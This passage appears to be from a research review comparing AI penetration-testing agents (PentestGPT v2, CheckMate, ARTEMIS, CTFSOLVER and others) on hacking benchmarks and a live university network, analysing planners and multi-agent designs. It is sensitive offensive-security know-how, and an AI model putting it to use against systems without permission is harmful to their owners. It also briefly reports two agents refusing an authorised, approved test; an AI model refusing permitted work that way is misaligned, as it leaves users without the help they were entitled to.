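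Once the planner has chosen a branch, the index also determines what the agent does there. The agent gathers more information if the index is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. Between those values, the language model is given the four signals and decides. If the index is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the planner prunes the branch, and the agent stops working on it. A newly discovered password can reopen a pruned branch if it supplies something the branch was missing.

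### An example with two branches

Suppose the agent looking for the billing records can try either the staff website or the machine called Archive. It has tried each twice, succeeding the first time and failing the second. The model initially gave the website a promise score of 0.9 because the site seems to run old software with a serious flaw. It gave Archive only 0.7, although the agent already has a working password for it. After these attempts, the scores have fallen to 0.68 for the website and 0.58 for Archive.

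| | Staff website | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, P | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Estimated steps left | 12 | 4 |
| Horizon after rescaling, H | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence, E | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Context load, C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Success rate, S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty index, D | 0.62 | 0.245 |
| Bonus for few attempts | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Final score, U | 1.55 | 1.64 |

For the website, the index is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62. For Archive, it is 0 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.245. The planner chooses Archive, and because Archive's index is below 0.3, the agent goes straight to the attack. Without the difficulty term, the planner would have chosen the website, by 1.86 to 1.76.

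If the next attempt on Archive fails, its score falls to 1.34, while the website's rises to 1.64 because the agent has gone longer without working on it. The agent would then return to the website, but only to gather information, because the website's index is still above 0.6. A single failure can therefore make the agent switch paths instead of staying on one indefinitely.

With only two active branches, the formula's rescaling always gives one a horizon of 0 and the other a horizon of 1, even if the model estimates eight steps for one and nine for the other.

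Pruning also depends heavily on the context load, which may have little to do with how hard the target is. If the success rate is adjusted in the usual way, by adding one success and one failure to the count, three failures in a row give a rate of 0.2. A branch with that record, the longest horizon and the weakest evidence on the scale has an index of 0.67 plus a fifth of its context load, so it can't pass 0.8 until the context is more than 65% full. Even after many more failures, the context would have to be more than 45% full.

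### What thinking mode adds

Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT v2 and four of the older frameworks with and without thinking mode. The table shows the percentage of the XBOW benchmark that each solved.

| Framework | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, on | Opus 4.5, off | Opus 4.5, on | Gemini 3 Pro, off | Gemini 3 Pro, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 45 | 53 | 47 | 54 | 41 | 48 |
| AutoPT | 43 | 50 | 44 | 51 | 38 | 45 |
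| PentestAgent | 52 | 61 | 54 | 60 | 46 | 54 |
| VulnBot | 48 | 56 | 50 | 58 | 43 | 51 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 76 | 85 | 81 | 91 | 76 | 79 |

Thinking improved every result by three to ten points. Deng and colleagues give the range as six to ten, but PentestGPT v2 gained only three with Gemini. Thinking did not close the gap between PentestGPT v2 and the older frameworks. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 led the best older framework by 24 points with or without thinking. When thinking was turned on, its lead grew from 27 points to 31 with Opus and shrank from 30 to 25 with Gemini.

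The pattern was similar on longer tasks. With thinking off, PentestGPT v2 took control of 10 or 11 of the 13 practice machines, depending on the model, and three of the five GOAD machines. No older framework took control of more than nine practice machines or two GOAD machines, even with thinking on.

More deliberation at each step was therefore no substitute for whatever PentestGPT v2 provides. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because a reasoning model is much more capable than a 2023 model even with thinking turned off. The original PentestGPT solved 27% of the benchmark with GPT-4o, 45% with GPT-5.2 with thinking off, and 53% with thinking on, so about two-thirds of the improvement was already present with thinking off.

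### How much of the gain is planning?

PentestGPT v2 differs from a bare agent in its tools and memory as well as its planner. Deng and colleagues added these parts one after another to a bare agent running GPT-5.2 in thinking mode.

| Version | XBOW benchmark | Practice machines, of 13 | GOAD machines, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
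| With the difficulty index and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory (full version) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On the XBOW benchmark, the planner accounts for nine of the 31 points gained (29%), tools for 45% and memory for 26%. On GOAD, the tools made no difference, while the planner and the memory each added one machine. This roughly fits Deng and colleagues' theory that tools matter most on short tasks and planning on long ones, but a gain of one machine is small. The full version compromised the same four machines in all three trials, so its score was not due to luck, but Deng and colleagues don't report how much the partial versions' results varied.

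The order in which the parts were added also matters. The memory keeps a database of machines, passwords and open connections, and it uses the agent's position in the tree to select what the model sees. Some of the memory's value may therefore depend on the tree, and some of the planner's value may depend on the tools. The most useful comparison would have been a version with tools and memory but no planner. If that version had also compromised four GOAD machines, it would have shown that the agent needed better notes rather than better search.

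The planner combines a tree maintained by code, a rule for choosing branches, the difficulty index, and pruning. Deng and colleagues conclude that difficulty-guided search provides benefits beyond the tree structure alone, but their main ablation does not test the tree without the difficulty index. The closest evidence comes from the runs they used to tune the system. The agent completed 68.4% of sub-tasks without the difficulty term in the branch score and 73.8% with the chosen setting. Doubling the term's weight lowered the result to 69.8%, because the agent avoided hard paths that would have worked.

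A gain of 5.4 points is plausible but probably a little high, because the setting was chosen for scoring best on those same runs. The tuning runs also used GPT-4o, so they don't measure what the difficulty term adds to a reasoning model.

The planner changed how the agent behaved. On the 13 practice machines, the original PentestGPT explored an average of 3.2 branches and went 12.4 steps deep before changing direction, while PentestGPT v2 explored 7.8 branches and changed direction after 5.1 steps.

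Falafel, a hard machine, shows how this can help. Both systems obtained scrambled passwords from a website's database. The original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to recover the administrator's password and never looked for another way in. In PentestGPT v2, repeated failures raised the difficulty index, so the agent looked for other ways past the login page. The planner prompted that change, but the method came from a document the agent then retrieved, which described a quirk in the website's programming language that let it log in without the password. The memory kept the further passwords the agent found on the way to full control.

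### A path that the planner gave up too early

PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 machines, PlayerTwo. Breaking in required understanding a game's custom communication protocol, which had no public documentation. The agent identified the service and created branches for testing it. But the model couldn't estimate how many steps remained, the first three attempts failed, and the difficulty index rose until the planner pruned the right branch.

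Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't distinguish a path that is difficult but manageable from one that is new and requires creative reasoning. Both produce repeated failures, weak evidence and a long estimated horizon. A human tester might persist for hours with an unknown protocol because each failure reveals something about how it works, but the index counts the failures against the branch.

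In the tuning runs, the chosen rule, with a threshold of 0.8, wrongly pruned 2.8% of branches and wasted an average of 4.1 attempts on hopeless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut wrongful pruning to 1.2% but increased the waste to 6.9 attempts. As models get better at unfamiliar problems, the best threshold will probably rise, so a fixed rule tuned on an older model could prune a newer model's branches too early.

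The same weakness may have shown up in a live competition. From May to August 2025, PentestGPT v2 attempted 13 newly released HackTheBox machines using Claude Opus 4.1. It completed all eight of the easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the highest difficulty category. It ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. The solutions weren't public, so the result is good evidence that the system works on new targets. It doesn't show what the planner contributed, because no plain agent using the same model took part.

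### CheckMate's classical planner

A team led from Northwestern University took a different approach to planning in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The team first compared existing systems on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications from Vulhub, a public collection. They measured progress by milestones such as finding an exploitable weakness, obtaining a way to exploit it, and getting an interactive command line on the target.

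Unmodified Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was the best system and led at almost every milestone. PentestAgent, one of the strongest specialised frameworks, never got past the stage of obtaining a method of attack.

The frameworks ran on o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, so this comparison doesn't show on its own that the plain loop is better. When Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code on o4-mini too, it didn't locate an exploitable weakness in any application. PentestAgent, a specialised framework, did better with the same model. Sonnet 4.5 also failed at this stage when they ran it in OpenInterpreter, another general agent. The strong result therefore needed both Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5. Poor integration could partly explain Claude Code's result with o4-mini, since Claude Code was built for Anthropic's models.

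Even the winning combination wasted a lot of effort. It scanned a target thoroughly in one run and superficially in the next, abandoned half-finished attacks, and wrote its own scripts when established tools would have been faster. Wang and colleagues built CheckMate to do the planning outside the model.

CheckMate uses a classical planner, a type of program that predates language models by decades. The planner represents the situation as a list of facts. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts that become true afterwards. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, where each action's preconditions are true when the agent takes it. In the billing example, opening the shared folder requires a connection to Archive and a valid password. If the agent has the connection but no password,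 the planner rules out opening the folder and looks for actions that could produce one.

A normal classical planner has to know the effects of every action in advance, which is impossible in hacking, because nobody knows what a scan will find. CheckMate leaves such effects blank until the agent has carried out the action. One round works like this:

1. The planner checks whether the known facts are enough to reach the goal. If they are, it carries out the sequence.
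2. If they aren't, it lists all the actions that are currently possible.
3. A language model chooses the most promising one.
4. An agent runs the action, using a prepared command with the target's details filled in.
5. Ordinary code or a language model turns the output into new facts, and the next round begins.

CheckMate's classical planner records every fact, lists every available option and avoids repeating completed actions, but the language model still chooses which option to pursue. Because CheckMate doesn't use a formula for this choice, as PentestGPT v2 does, it needs no estimate of difficulty, but it also has no equivalent of PentestGPT v2's rule for abandoning a path.

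CheckMate obtained an interactive command line in 88% of its attempts, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate spent an average of $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task, 53% less money and 54% less time than Claude Code. When each system tried every task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three attempts on 75% of the tasks.

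In one case, CheckMate took three steps and Claude Code took 26. Claude Code's first scans failed because they lacked the necessary permissions. It then wrote its own scanning programs and searched in several overlapping passes, when it could have rerun the original scans with higher permissions. This was at least as much a mistake in using a tool as a failure of planning, and a better model might avoid it.

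Wang and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of improving Claude Code. One let it retrieve information about thousands of specialised tools and attack modules, and the other had it keep a structured plan in a file and update it after every command.

| System | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | $0.56 | 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Code with retrieval | $0.86 | 11.8 minutes |
| Claude Code with a written plan | $1.11 | 10.6 minutes |
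| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 minutes |

Retrieval alone produced about two-thirds of CheckMate's cost saving but only about a sixth of its time saving. The written plan alone produced a little over a third of each saving. CheckMate has prepared commands as well as a planner, and neither simpler version had both knowledge of the tools and an explicit plan. A version of Claude Code with both might have come close to CheckMate without any classical planning. All four systems broke into every target at least once, so this test mainly measures efficiency.

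### Why some planners do not help

An external plan is useful only if the rest of the system acts on it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 to test 13 open-source frameworks and two plain coding agents on selected XBOW challenges. The plain agents scored 72 and 69 points, more than most of the frameworks. The original PentestGPT, with its task tree, scored 18, and VulnBot, with its task graph, scored 27.

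But LuaN1aoAgent, which also plans with a graph, scored 83 and did best on the hard challenges, with 15 points against five for each plain agent. Scores on these challenges rise in steps of five, so its lead over the plain agents is probably two challenges.

LuaN1aoAgent keeps one graph of tasks and another that records how its findings support one another. After a failure, it changes the graphs directly, so the next decision starts from the corrected plan. VulnBot also uses graphs, but its later phases can't use anything the first phase missed. In the CHYing framework, the planner usually suggests two options, but the agent that receives them often just takes the first. Peng and colleagues point out that the framework then follows only one path, though it is meant to explore several.

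These comparisons are better evidence about complete systems than about graphs and trees. For example, removing LuaN1aoAgent's knowledge base raised its score from 83 to 90, so other components can easily hide the effect of a planner. A plain agent beating a badly designed planner also doesn't show that planning is useless, and a good planner appeared to help most on the hard challenges.

### Could the benefit last?

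The evidence for planning outside the model comes almost entirely from models released in 2025. CheckMate's advantage is over Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and PentestGPT v2's main results come from GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some supporting measurements come from an older model, GPT-4o, which produced the horizon estimates in the pilot study and the runs used for tuning. However, the settings tuned on GPT-4o worked well with three much newer models, which suggests that Deng and colleagues' planner isn't tailored to the faults of one model.

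On short tasks, newer models without an external planner have already caught up with older models that have one. Dhakal and colleagues note that plain Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on the XBOW benchmark, while PentestGPT v2's best result, with Opus 4.5, was 91%. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't measure what the planner would add to GPT-5.5. Newer plain agents have also completed long attacks on simulated networks, which Deng and colleagues' theory gave no reason to expect so soon.

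Research on formal planning shows how quickly models can take over this kind of work. In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward and found the models strong but inconsistent. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested older and newer models on 360 planning puzzles, such as moving blocks or delivering goods. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner.

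Gemini still solved 231 puzzles when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so it wasn't just recognising familiar words. But its ability was uneven. It solved 16 of 45 puzzles about planetary rovers, while the best classical planner overall solved 31. The classical planners also typically needed only seconds on a single processor, while the language models used far more computation. An outside planner could therefore still save money after it stops improving the success rate.

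These puzzles state all the facts and the effect of every action at the start, whereas a hacking agent has to discover the facts and may have to keep track of them through hundreds of commands. Gemini's result is good evidence that models can now do the deduction that CheckMate gives to its planner, but much weaker evidence that they can keep an accurate list of facts for that long.

Difficulty estimation may be trainable too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to succeed. The training rewarded estimates that matched the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12.

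The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it would probably fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Predicting failure could help an agent decide which targets to skip, but choosing between two paths into one target depends more on telling good attempts from bad ones. Hathidara's results therefore suggest that PentestGPT v2's planner is still useful, although results from a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence of what a leading model could learn.

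To show that a model can replace an outside planner, researchers would have to compare two agents with the same model, tools and memory, only one of which has the planner. They would need to use long tasks and run each agent enough times to rule out luck. If the planner no longer raised the success rate, the model would have replaced its most important function. There would be little reason to keep the planner if it also no longer saved time or money.

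Failed runs would provide another check on whether models are taking over the planner's job. If they are, Type B failures should become rarer in plain agents with each model generation, and those agents should abandon bad paths sooner without an outside rule. An agent that chose to write its own plan in a file would still count as evidence of this, because the model would be deciding what to record and when to change course.

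Deng and colleagues' prediction would hold if the planner kept helping about as much on long tasks over several generations of models. They published the step-by-step ablation only for GPT-5.2, so it can't yet show whether the planner's contribution is changing.

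## Several cooperating agents compared with one

PentestGPT v2 and CheckMate leave much of their planning to ordinary code. Many other frameworks give the planning to a second language model, and some add a third to check the work. One reason for using several agents is to keep each one's history short. He and colleagues describe multi-agent systems mainly as a remedy for models that do worse as their context fills up. Separate agents can also have specialist prompts, check one another's results and work at the same time. In the billing example, one agent could read the staff website while another explores Archive, and a third could confirm that the files they find are billing records.

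When several agents divide a task, information can get lost whenever one reports to another, each agent needs its own instructions, and an agent that depends on another has to wait for it. Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends a great deal on the task.

### An executor, an evaluator and a planner

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) added roles to an agent one at a time while keeping the model fixed. They chose 30 challenges from the XBOW benchmark, covering 14 kinds of flaw, and solved them by hand first so they could see where each run went wrong.

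Bouchari and colleagues' simplest design is a lone executor, which is close to a plain tool loop. The next design adds an evaluator, which scores the executor's stated reason for each command before the command runs. A low score blocks the command and sends the executor feedback, at most three times per action. The full team also has a planner, which explores the website briefly and writes a plan for the other two. For comparison, they ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5, but usage limits allowed only one attempt per challenge.

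| Model | Design | Attempts per challenge | Solved at least once, of 30 | Successful runs | Average cost per run | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Executor | 3 | 9 | Not reported | $1.43 | 162 seconds |
| GPT-5 | Executor | 3 | 19 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 337 seconds |
| GPT-5 | Executor and evaluator | 3 | 19 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 799 seconds |
| GPT-5 | Planner, executor and evaluator | 3 | 19 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 926 seconds |
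| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 1 | 19 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 | 285 seconds |

Replacing GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, with GPT-5 more than doubled the number of challenges solved. Adding a planner and an evaluator to the executor left that number unchanged but made success more consistent. The full team solved 16 challenges in all three runs, compared with 12 for the executor alone. The full team also had eight more successful runs in total. If runs are independent, that difference is about two and a half standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The evaluator accounted for five of those runs and the planner for three, and either gain on its own could be due to chance.

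The team saved money mainly by failing sooner. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design, but a lone executor that had gone wrong often continued to the limit of 50. In one failed run, it had found a way past a website's filter by step 31, then spent the remaining steps searching image files for the flag. The full team usually stopped after about 40 steps. Late steps are the most expensive because the model has to reread the whole history each time, so cutting them saves more than cutting the same number of early steps. The average cost of a success was $1.80 for the lone executor and $1.00 for the full team, although the team's runs took almost three times as long.

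The planner identified the right kind of flaw in 23 challenges, and the other two agents solved 19 of those. Three of the four they didn't solve required a web browser, which none of the agents had. Neither the team nor Claude Code recognised the flaw in the other seven challenges. Adding roles would not have given the team a browser, and it is unlikely to help when the underlying model doesn't recognise the flaw.

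The scores of 19 are not equivalent, because the GPT-5 designs had three attempts at each challenge and Claude Code had one. On a single attempt, the three GPT-5 designs would solve an average of 15, 16.7 and 17.7 challenges, compared with Claude Code's 19. Claude Code might have solved more with two further attempts, so the results don't show that it had reached the same limit as the others. They also don't show that it is the better scaffold, since it ran on a different model and may have been lucky on its only attempt.

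Bouchari and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 only as a lone executor, so we can't tell whether the extra roles would have helped an older model more. A test outside security suggests they might have. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), dividing the work among several agents slightly improved the results of non-reasoning models and made them more consistent, but slightly lowered the results of reasoning models. The paper suggests that a reasoning model benefits from seeing the instructions for every role at once, though this meant the single agent used about four times as many tokens.

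### Thirteen frameworks on one model

The DeepSeek test by Peng and colleagues covered a much wider range of designs. Of its 22 XBOW challenges, nine were easy, nine medium and four hard. Every system attempted each challenge twice. A flag earned two, three or five points depending on the difficulty, for a maximum score of 130.

Three of the 13 frameworks worked as single agents in practice. They scored 77, 68 and 55 points and all finished in the top six, while the other ten averaged 51. The two plain coding agents also beat most of the multi-agent frameworks. But the two best systems, CTFSOLVER with 88 points and LuaN1aoAgent with 83, both use several agents.

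After reading the logs, Peng and colleagues concluded that single agents did well because these challenges require quick cycles of trying something, reading the response and adjusting. An agent that does all three steps itself keeps every clue. Many of the multi-agent teams were also badly organised. In H-Pentest, three planners advised the same executor, sometimes with conflicting suggestions. In another framework, the executor reported so little after a failure that the planner assigned almost the same task again.

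CTFSOLVER avoids most of these problems. One agent surveys the website and suggests several lines of attack, which identical agents then pursue in parallel. Each has at most 30 rounds, and all stop once one succeeds. The agents rarely need to communicate, and Peng and colleagues consider this phase closer to several independent single agents than to a team.

Using several agents did not necessarily take more tokens than using one. On the medium challenges it solved, CTFSOLVER made an average of 111 calls to the model, while XBow-Competition, the best single-agent framework, made 47. Both used about 1.5 million tokens, because a single agent's history grows and the model must process it again at every step. Solving time varied far more. CTFSOLVER needed about ten minutes per solved medium challenge, roughly the same as plain Claude Code, while LuaN1aoAgent needed 54 minutes and the slowest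 team, newmapta, needed almost two and a half hours.

Peng and colleagues then ran CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition on four other models.

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 88 | 77 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | 7 |

If better reasoning made teams unnecessary, CTFSOLVER's lead should shrink with stronger models, but the table is poor evidence for a trend in either direction. The lead shrank with Opus 4.6 and doubled when DeepSeek's reasoning model replaced the ordinary one. Most of that increase came from one hard challenge, worth ten points over two runs, which XBow-Competition no longer solved. Software limits also affected the results. Gemini sometimes reached CTFSOLVER's limit of 30 rounds when it was close to a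 solution. XBow-Competition ends a run whenever the model replies without using a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes did this after only about 20 rounds.

With DeepSeek, all three single-agent frameworks failed a challenge that required combining two flaws. The multi-agent frameworks LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark solved it in one of their two runs, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the explicit records these frameworks keep of their findings. With Opus 4.6, all three single agents solved it reliably without such records.

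The XBow-Competition framework includes a helper agent and lets the model decide when to use it. Opus 4.6 was the only model that did. On a few harder challenges, it gave the helper one part of the problem, and in one case the helper was able to finish an attack because its history wasn't cluttered with earlier attempts.

### Checking whether an attack worked

A separate checker is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the agent it checks. Suppose an agent reports 20 flaws, of which eight are real. A checker that confirms 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the false ones leaves about seven real flaws and one false one. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent and confirms 90% of the false flaws too, about seven real and 11 false remain, so the reports are no more reliable than before.

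Bouchari and colleagues' evaluator was a weak check in this sense. It ran on the same model as the executor and judged one proposed command at a time, without seeing the full history. When it had no plan to refer to, it rejected more commands as challenges got harder, and failing runs tended to become a loop of rejections and new proposals. Its judgement of whether a command seemed sensible also couldn't be tested until the command was run.

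*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system with three agent roles. A coordinator plans the attack and either runs commands itself or delegates tasks to sandbox agents. Each sandbox agent has its own history, but they all share one isolated computing environment, so each can use files or passwords that the others save there. A validation agent carries out each proposed attack and returns a pass or fail with evidence, such as data that the attack exposed or changed.

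On the XBOW benchmark, MAPTA's coordinator worked without the rest of the team, and the flag served as the check. MAPTA's lead over plain Codex therefore doesn't show whether several agents are better than one. Part of the lead may come from reasoning effort, which was high for MAPTA and medium for Codex.

The full team examined ten open-source applications with access to their source code. It found 19 flaws in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. David and Gervais required a working demonstration for every finding, which makes these results more credible than unverified findings. But they didn't test one agent working alone on the same applications or report how many proposed attacks the validation agent rejected, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

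Testing for a flaw by carrying out an attack can also give the wrong answer. A real flaw may not work in the test environment, and an attack may succeed only because the application is meant to allow the action. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an article by the software-testing company Include Security, gives the common example of data that an agent can read without permission because its owner meant it to be public. Recognising this requires knowledge of the business, which another copy of the same model probably also lacks.

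Even in a CTF, something other than the agent needs to check the flag. The homepage of one of Peng and colleagues' challenges contains a string that decodes to a joke in curly brackets. Three frameworks, two of them single agents, submitted it as the flag. CTFSOLVER made the same mistake when running on Opus 4.6, as did XBow-Competition on GPT-5.2, so stronger models did not eliminate it.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

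The targets so far were small enough for one agent to explore. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several agents search a large university's computer science networks for flaws, with the university's permission. The networks had about 8,000 machines. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped.

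Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, a multi-agent framework for hacking. A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and can start any number of sub-agents. Another component writes a tailored prompt for each sub-agent. A triage module then checks whether each reported flaw is relevant, tries to reproduce it and rates its severity.

One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout. The other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten hours of each run because the professionals had up to that long. The score combined the severity of each flaw with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

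| Participant | Model | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Mixture | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version beat five professionals and Codex beat two. CyAgent, a simple single-agent scaffold for security tasks, beat none. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, and MAPTA, running GPT-5, refused the task, while the Incalmo framework got stuck early on. The same models did not refuse when ARTEMIS used them, so Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero because of how their software presented the task, and their scores are weak evidence of their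 hacking ability.

All three systems used GPT-5, and ARTEMIS scored 53, Codex 39 and CyAgent 19. This is good evidence that the scaffold mattered on a large network, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of having several agents. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours, averaging almost three sub-agents at a time. A fairer comparison would have restarted Codex on one part of the network after another until it had spent as much as ARTEMIS. On severity alone, ARTEMIS scored 29 and Codex 26, so most of ARTEMIS's lead over Codex came from finding technically harder flaws. Each system had only one run.

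On Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. They had not expected a large gain, because ARTEMIS is meant to organise long tasks across many machines and each of these challenges involves only one.

The gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS was larger than the gap between ARTEMIS and Codex. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between versions to differences in the models' security knowledge. The mixed version may also have benefited from supervisors that behaved differently, but its sub-agents ran on a different model too, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The mixed version cost $944 for 16 hours, compared with $291 for the GPT-5 version.

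Even with the triage module, reports from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were valid less often than Codex's. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code, but the website had only sent it back to the login page. Repeating the request would have produced the same code, so a checker that read the response the same way would have confirmed the mistake.

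The sub-agents were most useful for following up leads. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS started a sub-agent as soon as a scan found something interesting. However, ARTEMIS also moved on quickly. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through its remote-access page. ARTEMIS reported minor faults on that page but missed the serious one, partly because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty, like that of Bouchari and colleagues' agents, was recognising where to look.

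### Dividing one line of thought, or running many

In Bouchari and colleagues' system, the planner, evaluator and executor each handle part of a single line of reasoning, whereas CTFSOLVER's attacking agents and ARTEMIS's sub-agents can pursue different lines of reasoning at the same time.

Research outside security has found little benefit in the first arrangement once a single agent gets the same resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies in which agents debated or otherwise worked together, mostly on reasoning problems. The team beat a single agent's one attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers. In data from one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%.

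Debates are also expensive. If K agents each give an answer in T rounds and read one another's latest answers in between, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to nine separate answers, so comparing the debate with one answer would be very unfair to the single agent.

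Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of why discussion may help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose each agent is right with probability p. Discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. One round then changes the share of right answers by

(1 − p)a − pb

If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers but changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones, it raises the accuracy of agents that are right 60% of the time by six percentage points. It lowers the accuracy of agents that are right 90% of the time by six points, because they have few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. This calculation uses the same rates for both groups, but a better model would probably also be harder to mislead, so the loss could be smaller in practice.

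*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require several linked facts. With the same limit on thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat five kinds of team across three model families, except when a single agent could no longer make good use of its context. This exception matters for hacking because a long attack can produce far more text than a reasoning problem.

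Another difference is that hacking agents can collect new information. If every agent has the same facts, discussion can only help them interpret those facts. Agents that explore different machines may each find something the others need, such as a password on one machine and the login page that accepts it on another. Sharing these discoveries can make possible an attack that no agent could have completed with only its own findings.

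According to Include Security, the winners of the BSidesSF 2026 CTF ran several models on the challenges at once. GPT-5.4-mini quickly solved the easiest ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slower but reasoned most deeply. A coordinating model passed useful discoveries between the agents and sent new prompts to any that seemed stuck.

This arrangement probably won on speed more than ability. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, so they were ranked by time. Include Security's contestant ran Claude Code in several windows with a one-sentence prompt and a little human steering, and solved almost every challenge but was too slow for the top ten. Anthropic likewise attributes part of Claude's speed in a 2025 competition to running several copies on different challenges.

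Better reasoning mainly reduces the need to split one line of thought among separate agents, because a single model can plan, act and notice its own mistakes. In Bouchari and colleagues' test, GPT-5 solved as many challenges alone as it did with a planner and an evaluator, so adding those roles only made it more consistent and lowered its cost. Better reasoning is less likely to replace checks based on evidence, because even a very capable model can misread what it has done.

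Running agents in parallel loses value more slowly as models improve. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 83%. If a better model succeeds in 90%, extra attempts add little except speed. But stronger models also take on harder targets, where each attempt is less likely to succeed, and in a network of 8,000 machines, many agents can each work on something different.

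Parallel work doesn't necessarily require a hacking framework, though, since general coding agents such as Claude Code can start their own helpers. In Bouchari and colleagues' test, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 rarely did so. It failed a challenge that required sending several requests at almost the same moment, because it never identified that requirement.

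## Purpose-built attack tools and high-level commands

Adding agents divides the reasoning among them, but each agent still has to produce commands that work. Some frameworks instead replace the command line with a short list of high-level actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. The model chooses an action, and ordinary software determines how to perform it.

Specialised hacking software can add abilities, planning or both. A tested program that exploits a known flaw lets the agent break in even if the model couldn't have written the program. A task tree or a difficulty index helps the agent plan by choosing among actions it can already take. Lin and colleagues, for example, describe ARTEMIS as improving planning and execution without adding to the model's security knowledge. A ready-made exploit should lose its value when the model can reliably write one, and a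 task tree should lose its value when the model can manage a long attack by itself.

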